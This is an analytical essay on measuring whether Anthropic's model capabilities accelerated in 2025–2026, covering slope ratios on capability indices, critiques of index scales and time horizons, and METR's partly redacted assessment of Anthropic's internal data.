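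The next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, used a simpler measure, which was how far each model lay above the old trend. A line through Anthropic's eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rose 13.6 points a year. The earlier card's slopes were higher, at 15.5 to 15.7, probably because Anthropic corrected its anchor between the two cards. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, within the historical scatter, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above.

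Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend line. At 13.6 points a year, the line takes about five months to rise that far, so the model arrived about five months ahead of the trend. You can turn this into a local slope by assuming that Opus 4.6 lay exactly on the line. The line rose 2.3 points in the two months between the releases, so Mythos Preview gained 2.3 + 5.8, or 8.1 points, over Opus 4.6. That is about 48 points a year, or 3.6 times the old slope. Anthropic's own ratio for the same breakpoint was 4.3, which this calculation would also give if Opus 4.6 lay 1.7 points below the line.

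Small changes in the inputs change the ratio a lot. If Mythos Preview's score were off by 4 points in either direction, which is about the error Anthropic later reported for Claude Mythos 5, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.8 to 5.3. Changing the dates can have an even larger effect. If Mythos Preview were dated to February 24, when Anthropic's staff first had it, but Opus 4.6 were still dated to its release on February 5, the same 8.1-point gain would appear to take 19 days and the ratio would be more than 11. That figure is meaningless because Anthropic's staff presumably had Opus 4.6 before its release too.

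### Why one model cannot settle it

Even with a perfect score and perfect dates, one model could not show whether Anthropic had jumped ahead once or was now moving faster. To allow for both, add a jump of $J$ points to the bent line:

$$C(t) = a + b\,t + J\,[t > \tau] + c\,\max(0,\ t-\tau)$$

The bracket equals 1 after the breakpoint and 0 before it. The earlier models determine $a$ and $b$. If the break is at Opus 4.6, the only information about $J$ and $c$ is that Mythos Preview came out a sixth of a year later and 5.8 points above the old line:

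$$J + \tfrac{1}{6}\,c = 5.8$$

This equation has two unknowns, so many pairs of values satisfy it. With a jump of 5.8 points and no change in slope, Anthropic continues at 13.6 points a year from a higher level. With no jump, the slope rises to 48 points a year. A jump of about 3.5 points and a doubling of the slope fit equally well. The ratio of 3.6 comes from setting $J$ to zero, which the data cannot justify.

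The possibilities separate as new models arrive. Suppose the truth is a single jump, after which the old slope $b$ continues. If you still measure the average slope from the breakpoint to the latest model, $T$ years later, you get

$$\text{slope ratio} = 1 + \frac{J}{b\,T}$$

With $J = 5.8$ and $b = 13.6$, the ratio is 3.6 after two months, 1.9 after six months, 1.4 after one year and 1.2 after two years. The ratio suggests a jump if it keeps falling as more models are added, or a lasting change of pace if it holds steady.

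Anthropic's later system cards make a rough version of this test possible. In the Claude Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic estimated the model's score from 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches, and rescored two older models on the same 11. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, on June 9. The Claude Opus 5 card gives scores for Mythos 5, based on 67 benchmarks, and Opus 5, based on 40. The last column of the table below extends the 13.6-point line forward from the date of Mythos Preview.

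| Model | Release (2026) | AECI | Points above the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 7 | 158.3 | 5.8 |
| Opus 4.7 | April 16 | 154.1 | 1.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | May 28 | 155.5 | 1.1 |
| Mythos 5 | June 9 | 161.3 | 6.5 |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | 162.1 | 5.6 |

These scores come from different sets of evaluations and different fits, so differences of a point or less mean little. Anthropic's own figure for Opus 4.7, for example, was 1.0, not 1.3. But the pattern looks much more like a single jump than a lasting slope of 48 points a year. The three highest models lie about 6 points above the old line, and the distance does not grow between April and July. The average slope since Opus 4.6 was 3.6 times the old one at Mythos Preview, 2.4 times at Mythos 5 and 1.9 times at Opus 5. A single jump of 5.8 points would have produced ratios of 3.6, 2.3 and 1.9. A lasting slope of 48 would have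 put Opus 5 at about 173, well above its 95% interval of 158.0 to 167.3.

A smaller lasting change remains possible. If Anthropic's slope had doubled to 27 points a year from Mythos Preview onward, Opus 5 would have scored about 166, which is inside the interval around its actual score. A doubled slope would put scores only about 7 points above the old trend after six months and 14 points above it after a year. The scores up to July 2026 are therefore strong evidence against a lasting 3.6-fold change but weak evidence against a doubling.

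Opus 4.7 and 4.8 came out after Mythos Preview but were on the old trend, which suggests that whatever improved Mythos Preview did not at first improve all of Anthropic's models. Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the trend. It gained 6.6 points on Opus 4.8 in under two months, a local slope of 42 points a year, but only matched Mythos 5. Plausibly, a single advance reached the Mythos models in the spring and the Opus models in the summer. If so, a slope fitted to the Opus models alone would show a second dramatic acceleration, even though there was only one jump.

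None of this affects Anthropic's official slope ratio, which uses only frontier models. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 did not count because Mythos Preview had already scored higher. Opus 5 had the highest score so far, but Anthropic also treated it as a non-frontier model because its 0.8-point lead over Mythos 5 was far smaller than the error in either score. This is reasonable, but it leaves out a model that would have lowered the ratio. Anthropic did not interpret Opus 5 as a sign of further acceleration, though it called the evidence inconclusive.

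The public index gives only a partial check because Epoch AI's September data have no score for Mythos Preview, though they include the later models. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are almost exactly on the 14.3-point trend line through the eight earlier Claude models, while Fable 5 is 4.4 points above it and Opus 5 is 1.7 points above it. Fable 5's lead is about as large as the 95% margin for a new model, based on the scatter of the earlier ones. The public data therefore also suggest that the Mythos-class model was above the old trend, though less strongly than the AECI does, and they show no sign that Claude models kept moving further above it.

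Anthropic's next release, described in a card dated September 1, was Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again two configurations of a single model. The model's AECI score was on the trend of the Mythos-era models. Either a jump followed by the old pace or a modest, lasting increase in slope would produce that result.

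## Why the slope ratio depends on the scale

Every slope ratio so far depends on the assumption that an index point stands for the same amount of capability at 115 as at 160. Benchmark scores show fairly reliably which of two models is better, but the distance between the two depends on the formula that converts scores into points. A slope ratio compares two of these distances, each divided by the time it took, so changing the formula can change the ratio even if every model keeps its rank.

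Suppose a lab releases one model a year, and the models score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some capability scale. Squaring those scores or taking their logarithms would not change the models' order.

| Scale | Capability in years 1 to 4 | Yearly gains | Last gain ÷ first gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 |
| Squared | 1, 4, 9, 16 | 3, 5, 7 | 2.3 |
| Logarithm (base 2) | 0, 1, 1.58, 2 | 1, 0.58, 0.42 | 0.4 |

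The lab's progress is steady on the first scale, accelerating on the second and slowing down on the third. If all you know is that each model beat the one before, you have no reason to prefer any of these scales.

### Which changes of scale matter

New anchors or a new unit stretch the whole scale evenly, so they leave the ratio alone. An uneven stretch changes it. If $g$ is the function that converts the old scale to the new one, then approximately

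$$\text{new ratio} = \text{old ratio} \times \frac{g'(C_\text{after})}{g'(C_\text{before})}$$

Here $C_\text{before}$ and $C_\text{after}$ are typical capabilities in the two periods, and $g'$ is the factor by which the new scale stretches small gains at a given capability. For squaring, this factor is $2C$. The first gain is centered on 1.5 and the last on 3.5, so squaring stretches them by 3 and 7, and the ratio becomes 7/3.

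A smooth change of scale can turn steady progress into gradual acceleration, but it cannot create or remove a sudden bend. Models just before and just after a bend have nearly the same capability, so the change multiplies both slopes by nearly the same factor. A sudden bend is therefore better evidence of acceleration than a gradual one, provided that enough models lie close to it, and a single lab rarely has enough.

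Comparing how long two labs took to make the same improvement can avoid this problem. If one lab took twelve months to get from model A's level to model B's, and another took six, the second was twice as fast over that stretch on any scale that preserves the order. But a lab that keeps improving never covers the same stretch twice, so you can't test it for acceleration this way.

The S-curve is one assumption that does affect the ratio. Suppose successive yearly models score 50%, 70% and 90% on a benchmark. Different curves convert those scores into different gains:

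| Assumed curve | First gain | Second gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Cumulative normal curve | 0.52 | 0.76 | 1.4 |
| Logistic curve, as in the ECI | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.6 |
| Cauchy curve, with very long tails | 0.73 | 2.35 | 3.2 |

The last row is deliberately extreme, but the third row does not clearly fit the scores better than the first. When Ho and colleagues compared the straight line with the logistic curve, the line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the curve 86.4%. The choice of curve matters less in a full index than in this example, because many benchmarks overlap and the most influential ones have middling scores, where the curves nearly agree.

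The spread of difficulty among a benchmark's tasks determines its steepness, and the slope ratio also depends on the steepness we assume. In the earlier example with three models, GPT-4o mini was 8.6 points ahead of Llama 2-70B, and GPT-5 was 26.4 points ahead of GPT-4o mini. The models came out about a year apart, so the slope ratio was about 3.1. That example assumed both benchmarks were equally steep. If the harder one were 1.5 times as steep, the second gain would shrink to 17.6 points and the ratio to 2.0. (GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model, so neither ratio describes the industry's pace.) A real fit estimates steepness from models that took several of the same benchmarks, which works well only if there are enough such models.

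Choices of this sort can change the result substantially. Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration by METR ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

### Lewis's case against any vertical axis

The most thorough critique is *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026), which argues that a capability score needs two conversions: from test results to the trait the test measures, and from that trait to what people care about. Both conversions preserve rankings fairly well. If you get six questions right on a math test and I get four, you are probably better at math, but it doesn't follow that you are 50% better.

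Lewis's objection to the ECI begins with the first conversion. If you replaced every capability with its square and bent each benchmark's curve to compensate, the predicted scores would stay exactly the same. The only assumption that rules this out is that all benchmarks share the same S-curve, apart from its position and steepness. Lewis sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding jobs should all have the same relationship between score and capability. Without that assumption, the results determine little more than the order of the models.

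Education researchers face a similar problem when they join tests for different school years into one scale. Depending on the method, children's learning seems to speed up or slow down as they go through school. Those researchers have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, whereas the ECI has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have scores on only a minority of those benchmarks.

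Lewis also points out that people design benchmarks around the models of the day. A test that all current models pass, or all fail, is of little use, so designers aim for tests that separate current models from one another and from the next few. The tests behind the index therefore change as models improve. If progress slowed while designers produced tests that magnified ever smaller differences, the index might keep rising in a straight line.

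He applies this to the acceleration of 2024, when reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks in math, coding and multi-step reasoning. Suppose models steadily gain 10 points a year in knowledge and 20 in reasoning. An index that tests mainly knowledge before 2024 and mainly reasoning afterwards could show the pace doubling, although neither skill accelerated.

Lewis refitted the ECI and found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards were on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on extreme values. This fits his account, but he concedes that it would also fit an index that was working correctly. In the example, if enough models took both sets of tests, the fit would make the reasoning tests twice as steep, which would cancel the false acceleration. The greater steepness Lewis found may therefore reflect a distortion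 that the fit has already corrected, and it does not show how much distortion remains.

He finds some further support in the measures that Epoch AI compared. WeirdML, a single benchmark with relatively low steepness, was the only one of the four that showed no acceleration. Epoch instead attributes this to labs not having focused their reinforcement learning on tasks with so few attempts and no tools. Both explanations predict the same result, so the WeirdML result isn't evidence for one over the other.

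Lewis thinks METR's time horizons, which also accelerated in 2024, may share the flaw. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are single short actions, while most of the others require many steps, and progress seems to speed up at about the point where models move from the short tasks to the longer ones. Tasks with many steps magnify small improvements in each step. If a model's success rate on each step of a ten-step task rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of finishing the task rises from 35% to 60%. Both measures may show acceleration only because, in Lewis's words, they "start giving reasoning tests to the reasoning models".

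### Replies, and tests that could settle part of it

Lewis called the choice of S-curve relatively minor, since ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' plain rank order, but also said that the distances depend entirely on the curve. A reader replied that these claims seemed contradictory. Lewis answered that they were separate issues. Replacing the logistic curve with another curve for all benchmarks would leave the broad trend intact, but letting each benchmark have its own shape would remove the basis for measuring distances.

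Even with a correlation of 0.97, two scales can give very different slope ratios. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 correlate at 0.98 with their squares, but the ratio of the last gap to the first is 1 for the numbers and 2.3 for the squares. Lewis accepts that the choice of curve can change the gaps between neighboring models, and a single lab's latest slope depends on a few such gaps.

The same reader proposed three tests:

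- Refit the ECI with several common curves and see whether the acceleration survives.
- Score each model using only benchmarks that existed before it.
- Let a benchmark's steepness differ between models that came out before it and models that came out after it.

Lewis expected the acceleration to survive the first test and to shrink slightly in the second. He would not count that result as confirmation, but he would take failing the tests as strong evidence against the acceleration. He also suggested tests of his own, such as using only benchmarks of similar steepness, or reweighting the index by a rating of how much multi-step reasoning each benchmark requires.

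Tests like these probably can't address his general claim that no scale measures true capability. His explanation of 2024 is more specific, and a result that survives all of the tests should count against it to some degree. Outsiders can attempt most of the tests on the ECI, but not on the AECI.

Lewis conceded that even if newer benchmarks have tilted the index toward reasoning, the capabilities that matter may also depend more on reasoning as models improve. The index would then have changed along with what people want to measure. But the slopes before and after the change would measure somewhat different skills, so their ratio would be hard to interpret.

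### What saturation does at the top of the scale

Index distances are least certain among the best models, which determine the latest slope. Once nearly all benchmarks are saturated, the estimate depends on very small differences in score. On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.17, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to about 0.24 index points, while a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 4.1 points, about 17 times as much.

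Faulty questions can hide progress near the top of a benchmark. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's questions have no correct answer, and a model scores 96%. It has solved 96 of the 97 solvable questions in every hundred. A formula that assumes a maximum of 100% puts the model about eight points lower than one with the right maximum. The best models then bunch together, and the lab seems to slow down. Epoch AI allowed for this in its WeirdML index by rescaling scores to run from the guessing rate to the highest achievable score, but this requires knowing the true maximum.

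Very hard benchmarks create the opposite risk. Suppose earlier models all scored about 1% on a new test and the latest scores 30%. The latest model is 22 points ahead if the test's steepness is 0.17, but only 11 points ahead if the steepness is twice that. Scores near zero provide little evidence about which steepness is right. Results on other benchmarks would normally narrow the range, but if those benchmarks are saturated, the estimate may depend mostly on the penalty on extreme values.

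Anthropic was close to this position with Claude Mythos Preview, since most of its benchmarks were too easy for the model. A change of scale could explain the whole jump only if the index stretched about three and a half times as much just above Claude Opus 4.6 as below it. A gradual change in the scale would not do that, but an abrupt one is possible at the point where scores start to depend on a few hard tests because most of the others are saturated. I would not assume this happened, and Anthropic's checks with groups of benchmarks removed are evidence against it, but it is still possible given the error bars on individual scores.

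In 2026 Epoch changed how it estimates the ECI. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The uncertainty intervals still do not account for the possibility that the formula has the wrong shape.

### Scales tied to human time

An alternative is to tie the scale to something outside the test, as METR does with its time horizons. METR had 228 software tasks, and engineers usually made about four timed attempts at each. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, but METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks without usable measurements.

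Time horizons have the advantage of a unit that people understand. GPT-4's was about four minutes, which is meaningful without comparison to other models. The ECI, however, has no human baseline, and nobody has worked out what score would correspond to human-level AI, as Epoch's luke_emberson acknowledged in a LessWrong comment.

But even with a meaningful unit, one still has to choose which slope to calculate. Ho and colleagues' conversion between the two measures implies that the time horizon doubles about every 4.3 ECI points. If a lab gains 13 points every year, its slope on the index is constant, but its time horizon grows eightfold a year, so in minutes it gains eight times as much in the second year as in the first. One commenter on Lewis's post concluded that the ECI and time horizons express the same thing in different units.

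Lewis thinks measuring progress in plain minutes gives absurd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so in minutes that single update was a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI. Researchers usually take the logarithm of the time horizon, so that each doubling counts as the same amount of progress. Epoch did this before testing for acceleration because it makes the trend roughly straight. Using the logarithm is reasonable, but it is also a choice of scale.

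Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI models without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model series that improved steadily would move quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and then seem to slow down.

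This distortion mostly doesn't affect METR's published figures, because METR's straight-line method in effect produced an ability index labeled in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, those estimates almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons. The published trend is therefore more useful for measuring progress, but its minutes are a less literal measure of human time.

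The times also depend on who does the tasks. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired testers on tasks from maintaining METR's code. If everyone were ten times as fast on every task, all horizons would shrink by the same factor and the doubling time would not change. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler tested how much errors in the human times could affect the results. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The main untested worry is that stronger engineers may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look too short and could change the trend.

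Using an external unit limits which tests can be included. An index can include any benchmark with a suitable score, but a time horizon requires people to do the tasks, and their times must predict how difficult the tasks are for AI. Human times predict this well for METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian cite studies in which they did so poorly for video understanding and for a broad range of economically relevant work. The chart that they reanalyzed ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026. They warn that even if METR could build tasks longer than its present maximum of about 30 hours, the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI might flatten or steepen again beyond that point, and a straight-line fit would not reveal the change.

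## What METR measured at Anthropic in October 2026

By the summer of 2026, outsiders could read AECI scores in Anthropic's system cards. The scores did not show whether Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump or the start of a faster trend, and nobody outside the company could recompute the index on a different scale. METR was able to examine both issues during eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, which included scores for unreleased models. It reported its findings on November 5.

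### How METR did the study

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI inside the company. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

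METR's list of what it saw, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. METR called this access unprecedented. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

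METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it checked Anthropic's records of their scores instead of running its own tests. If Anthropic had tested its newer models with a better scaffold, or had let them use more computing power per question, METR could have found this out only from the records or the interviews.

METR dated each model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. The chart included unreleased models, which have no release date, and mixing two kinds of date would have distorted the slope. A trend of 29 points a year, roughly what METR found for the latest period, rises 3.3 points in the six weeks between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement. That is more than half of the model's lead over the old trend.

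The internal date also fits the question better. If AI is speeding up the research, a new model can start to help once the researchers have it, whether or not customers do.

### The main result and its interval

METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, Anthropic made as much progress in twelve months as it would have made in about 23 months at the earlier pace. METR's baseline was the average pace over those nineteen months, although some summaries describe it as the pace "a year earlier".

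The later trend on the published graph is 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Dividing by 1.9, the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one, gives an earlier trend of about 15 points a year, close to the 13.6 to 15.7 that Anthropic had reported in its system cards.

METR's 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models, which matters a lot when there are so few. For example, the eight Claude frontier models in Epoch AI's public data scatter enough that their slope could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 17 points a year, even if every score were exact. Dividing a later slope of 29 by those two values gives ratios of 2.4 and 1.7, before allowing for any error in the later slope. The true uncertainty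 is therefore wider than the interval, even if you accept the scale.

### What happens under other assumptions

The ratio also depends on how the index converts benchmark scores into points. When METR varied the assumed distribution of task difficulty within a benchmark, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

If a model solved every task below its own level and failed every task above it, its score would be the share of tasks below that level. For such a model, the logistic curve in the standard index amounts to assuming that task difficulty follows a particular bell-shaped distribution, with most tasks near the middle. If a benchmark has a longer tail of very hard tasks than this, a model has to improve more to get from 90% to 95%. Recent models have more scores in that range than older ones did, so assuming a longer tail makes recent progress look faster, and a shorter one slower.

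METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark results provide little reason to prefer 1.9 to the other estimates. Anthropic's pace would have nearly tripled at 2.9 but hardly changed at 1.1. If the interval around 1.1 has a similar relative width to the main one, it runs from about 0.9 to 1.6, which includes no acceleration. This sensitivity to the assumed distribution of difficulty is the most serious weakness in the index result. Some distributions may be more realistic than others, so the estimates may not be equally likely, but judging which are more realistic would require studying the tasks rather than the fit.

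Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which METR lists among its reasons for caution and which makes the choice of curve matter more.

In another check, METR included models from all developers, and the slope ratio fell from 1.9 for Claude models alone to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models, in which case the other developers' scores would be more inflated and 1.4 would be less reliable than 1.9.

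The first explanation requires an earlier slope of about 21 points a year, so that the later slope of 29 is only 1.4 times as large. Claude's earlier slope is well below 21 in both Anthropic's system cards and Epoch AI's public data. This is some evidence against the first explanation, but it is not decisive, because adding other developers' models can change the scale as well as the slope. The public scores could also be too low for the same reason as Anthropic's own, for instance if the tests of the time didn't capture everything early Claude models could do.

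METR also noted that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025. If so, the ratio could be misleading even if all the scores were correct, because it would partly reflect a return to normal speed. For example, if Anthropic's normal pace were 18 points a year, a pace of 29 would be a 60% rise rather than a 90% rise.

### Why the unreleased models matter

The scores Anthropic had published up to July 2026 looked much like a single jump. Mythos Preview was about 6 points above the old trend, and so were the best models that followed it. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models can argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

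A single jump and a faster pace would put the best model at different scores a year after the breakpoint. If the slope had risen from 15 to 29 points a year in October 2025, the best model of October 2026 would be about 14 points above the old trend. If there had instead been a single jump the size of the Mythos one, it would still be only about 6 points above.

The slope ratio alone separates the two less clearly. Suppose the old slope stayed at 13.6 points a year and the 5.8-point jump came a third of the way through the year. The average slope over the year would then be 1.4 times the old one. A bent line fitted to models spread evenly over the year would give a ratio of about 1.6, because it has to steepen to pass through the higher models. METR's estimate of 1.9 is above both figures, but the lower end of its interval is not, so the evidence against a single jump comes mainly from where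 the newest models lie.

The estimate's rise over time also suggests that the change is lasting. Anthropic's system card for a recent Haiku model (its small, cheap line) had put the ratio at about 1.7, and according to Mowshowitz, including additional internal models raised it to about 1.9. After a single jump, the ratio should fall as newer models are included. The rise is small compared with the interval, so it would be weak evidence by itself. But Brinsa reports that METR also concluded that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump.

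This part of the argument depends on a few models that only Anthropic can test, so outsiders can refit the points on the graph but cannot confirm that they are placed correctly.

### An outside reader's refits

A jump and a lasting change can also occur together. dprkay was concerned that the trend lines on METR's graph made one interpretation look stronger than the data did, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw the graph in several ways. The first version removed the lines.

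Before seeing the results, dprkay expected a substantial jump with Mythos, followed by a moderate acceleration as Anthropic's staff began using it. A fit with both a jump and an acceleration matched the data quite well. The slope after the jump was 1.63 times the slope before it, compared with METR's 1.9 for a fit with no jump. One would expect a lower figure once the fit allows a jump.

That version has the pace change as soon as Mythos Preview is available, which is too early, because researchers need time to learn to use a better model and whatever they discover with it still has to go into a training run. When dprkay delayed the change of slope until ten weeks after staff first had Mythos Preview, the ratio rose slightly, to 1.69. METR's fit puts the bend in October 2025, too early for Mythos to have caused it. If a model did cause it, dprkay suggests that it was Claude Opus 4.5.

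Another version left out the Mythos models, and the recent Opus models then rose 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 of the Mythos series. The two slopes cannot both last, because the Opus models would soon overtake the Mythos ones. In dprkay's view, the Opus models are partly catching up, since Anthropic can now train them on the output of Mythos models (distillation). Catching up may not explain everything, because Opus 5.5 and one of the unreleased models are close to the Mythos trend, which is steeper than the old one.

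The refits also raise a question about METR's decision to fit the data without a jump. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. At first dprkay took this as the reason for leaving out a jump, since a sudden increase in compute would be an obvious cause of one. But METR may have meant only that compute had not grown faster over the whole period, which would still allow one unusually large model. If better methods alone had produced Mythos Preview, it is hard to see why Opus 4.7, released nine days later, scored so much lower, unless Anthropic had used much less compute to train it.

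After these refits, dprkay's best guess was that METR is right that the pace was roughly twice the old one in the autumn of 2026, but that it was nearer 1.5 times for much of the year. The guess is reasonable, but the data can barely test it. A fit with a jump, a delay and two slopes has more parameters than METR's bent line, so it will match a handful of models more closely whether or not it is right. The error bars are wide enough that dprkay also thinks the pattern could be noise. The refits are most useful for showing how much of the 1.9 estimate depends on leaving out a jump. Allowing for one lowers the estimate by about 0.25, which still leaves a substantial acceleration.

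### METR's overall judgment

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. This conclusion is broader than the index result, although the two numbers are nearly the same. METR called its conclusion highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

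The range from 1.3 to 3 is the evaluators' judgment after weighing the index, the checks on it, the interviews and the rest of Anthropic's data. Mowshowitz calls it a confidence interval, but only the narrower range, from 1.5 to 2.8, was calculated from the scores. The wider range is the better guide to how uncertain the acceleration is, because it can reflect uncertainty about the choice of models and the scale. It is also harder to check, because outsiders cannot repeat the evaluators' weighing.

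The evaluators did not all agree. Most of the team accepted the estimate of about twofold, Brinsa reports, but the team was not unanimous.

METR's judgment draws on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version of the report. Mowshowitz reads the report as implying that the AECI is only the part of the case that METR could publish, and that the full case is stronger. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure about it. The hidden evidence is probably broadly consistent with the index, because METR would presumably have moved its overall estimate away from the index result if that evidence had clearly shown no acceleration, or a fivefold one. But METR's range still ran from 1.3 to 3, so the hidden evidence can't have settled the size of the acceleration.

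According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. That makes it less likely that they interpreted ambiguous data to fit their expectations.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the text. METR could say when Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended heavily on the removed information. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

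Anthropic did not redact the AECI scores of the unreleased models, so dprkay could refit them. METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is much harder to examine. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's redactions cover METR's reasons for that guess. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project and had not seen the full report. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

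The evaluators' independence matters more because outsiders can't check the evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to AI companies. That pressure is harder to remove because it applies to any evaluator that needs a lab's permission to do its work.

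Anthropic also dropped part of the study about halfway through. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities, but had not yet reached any conclusion. The slope estimate does not depend on this check, but without it, nobody outside Anthropic has verified the computing power figures that the company proposed to publish.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder for readers to check, but defended them on the grounds that the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up.

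McCandlish's agreement has some value because he could see the evidence that readers could not, but it is not independent confirmation. It is also hard to say which answer would have helped Anthropic. Chan and Huamani reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public when the assessment came out, and investors might welcome faster progress. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for AI companies to slow down, and evidence of acceleration makes regulation more likely.

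A committee of the British House of Commons has since asked for the full report. On December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to provide it. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and accepts that the redactions make them hard to verify, and she called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material, but does not prevent Anthropic from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

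## Whether AI is the cause of a steeper slope

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had about doubled does not by itself show why. To separate the effect of AI from that of other causes, you also need records of what the lab spent on computing power, how many people it hired, how it trained each model, and how much work its researchers now get done in a day.

### What else can steepen the slope

Labs get more chips and more staff every year, but growth at a steady rate doesn't steepen the slope. Suppose each doubling of training compute adds 5 index points. A lab that doubles its training compute once a year gains 5 points a year from it, and its trend is a straight line. The line steepens only if the doublings start to come faster. If they came every six months, the lab would gain 10 points a year. The same goes for researchers. To judge whether compute or headcount caused a steeper slope,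 you therefore have to know whether either began to grow faster around the breakpoint, which you can't work out from a total for one date.

Labs use compute to train their main models and to run many smaller experiments that test researchers' ideas. A log of the compute used to train each finished model would show whether the main training runs had begun to grow faster, but not whether researchers had more compute for experiments, which can help a lab find better methods even if its main runs stay on trend. Checking that would require monthly figures for compute by purpose. Anthropic proposed in September 2026 to report how it allocates compute, which would help if the figures went back to before the breakpoint. Todd puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, so Anthropic could probably afford to buy compute faster.

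Hiring records would show whether the research staff began to grow faster. METR quotes eleven Anthropic researchers, and dprkay notes that two of them brought up hiring. One ranked it above every other factor, and the other put it in the top two. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. Headcount doesn't measure quality, and a few exceptional people may matter more than a hundred ordinary ones.

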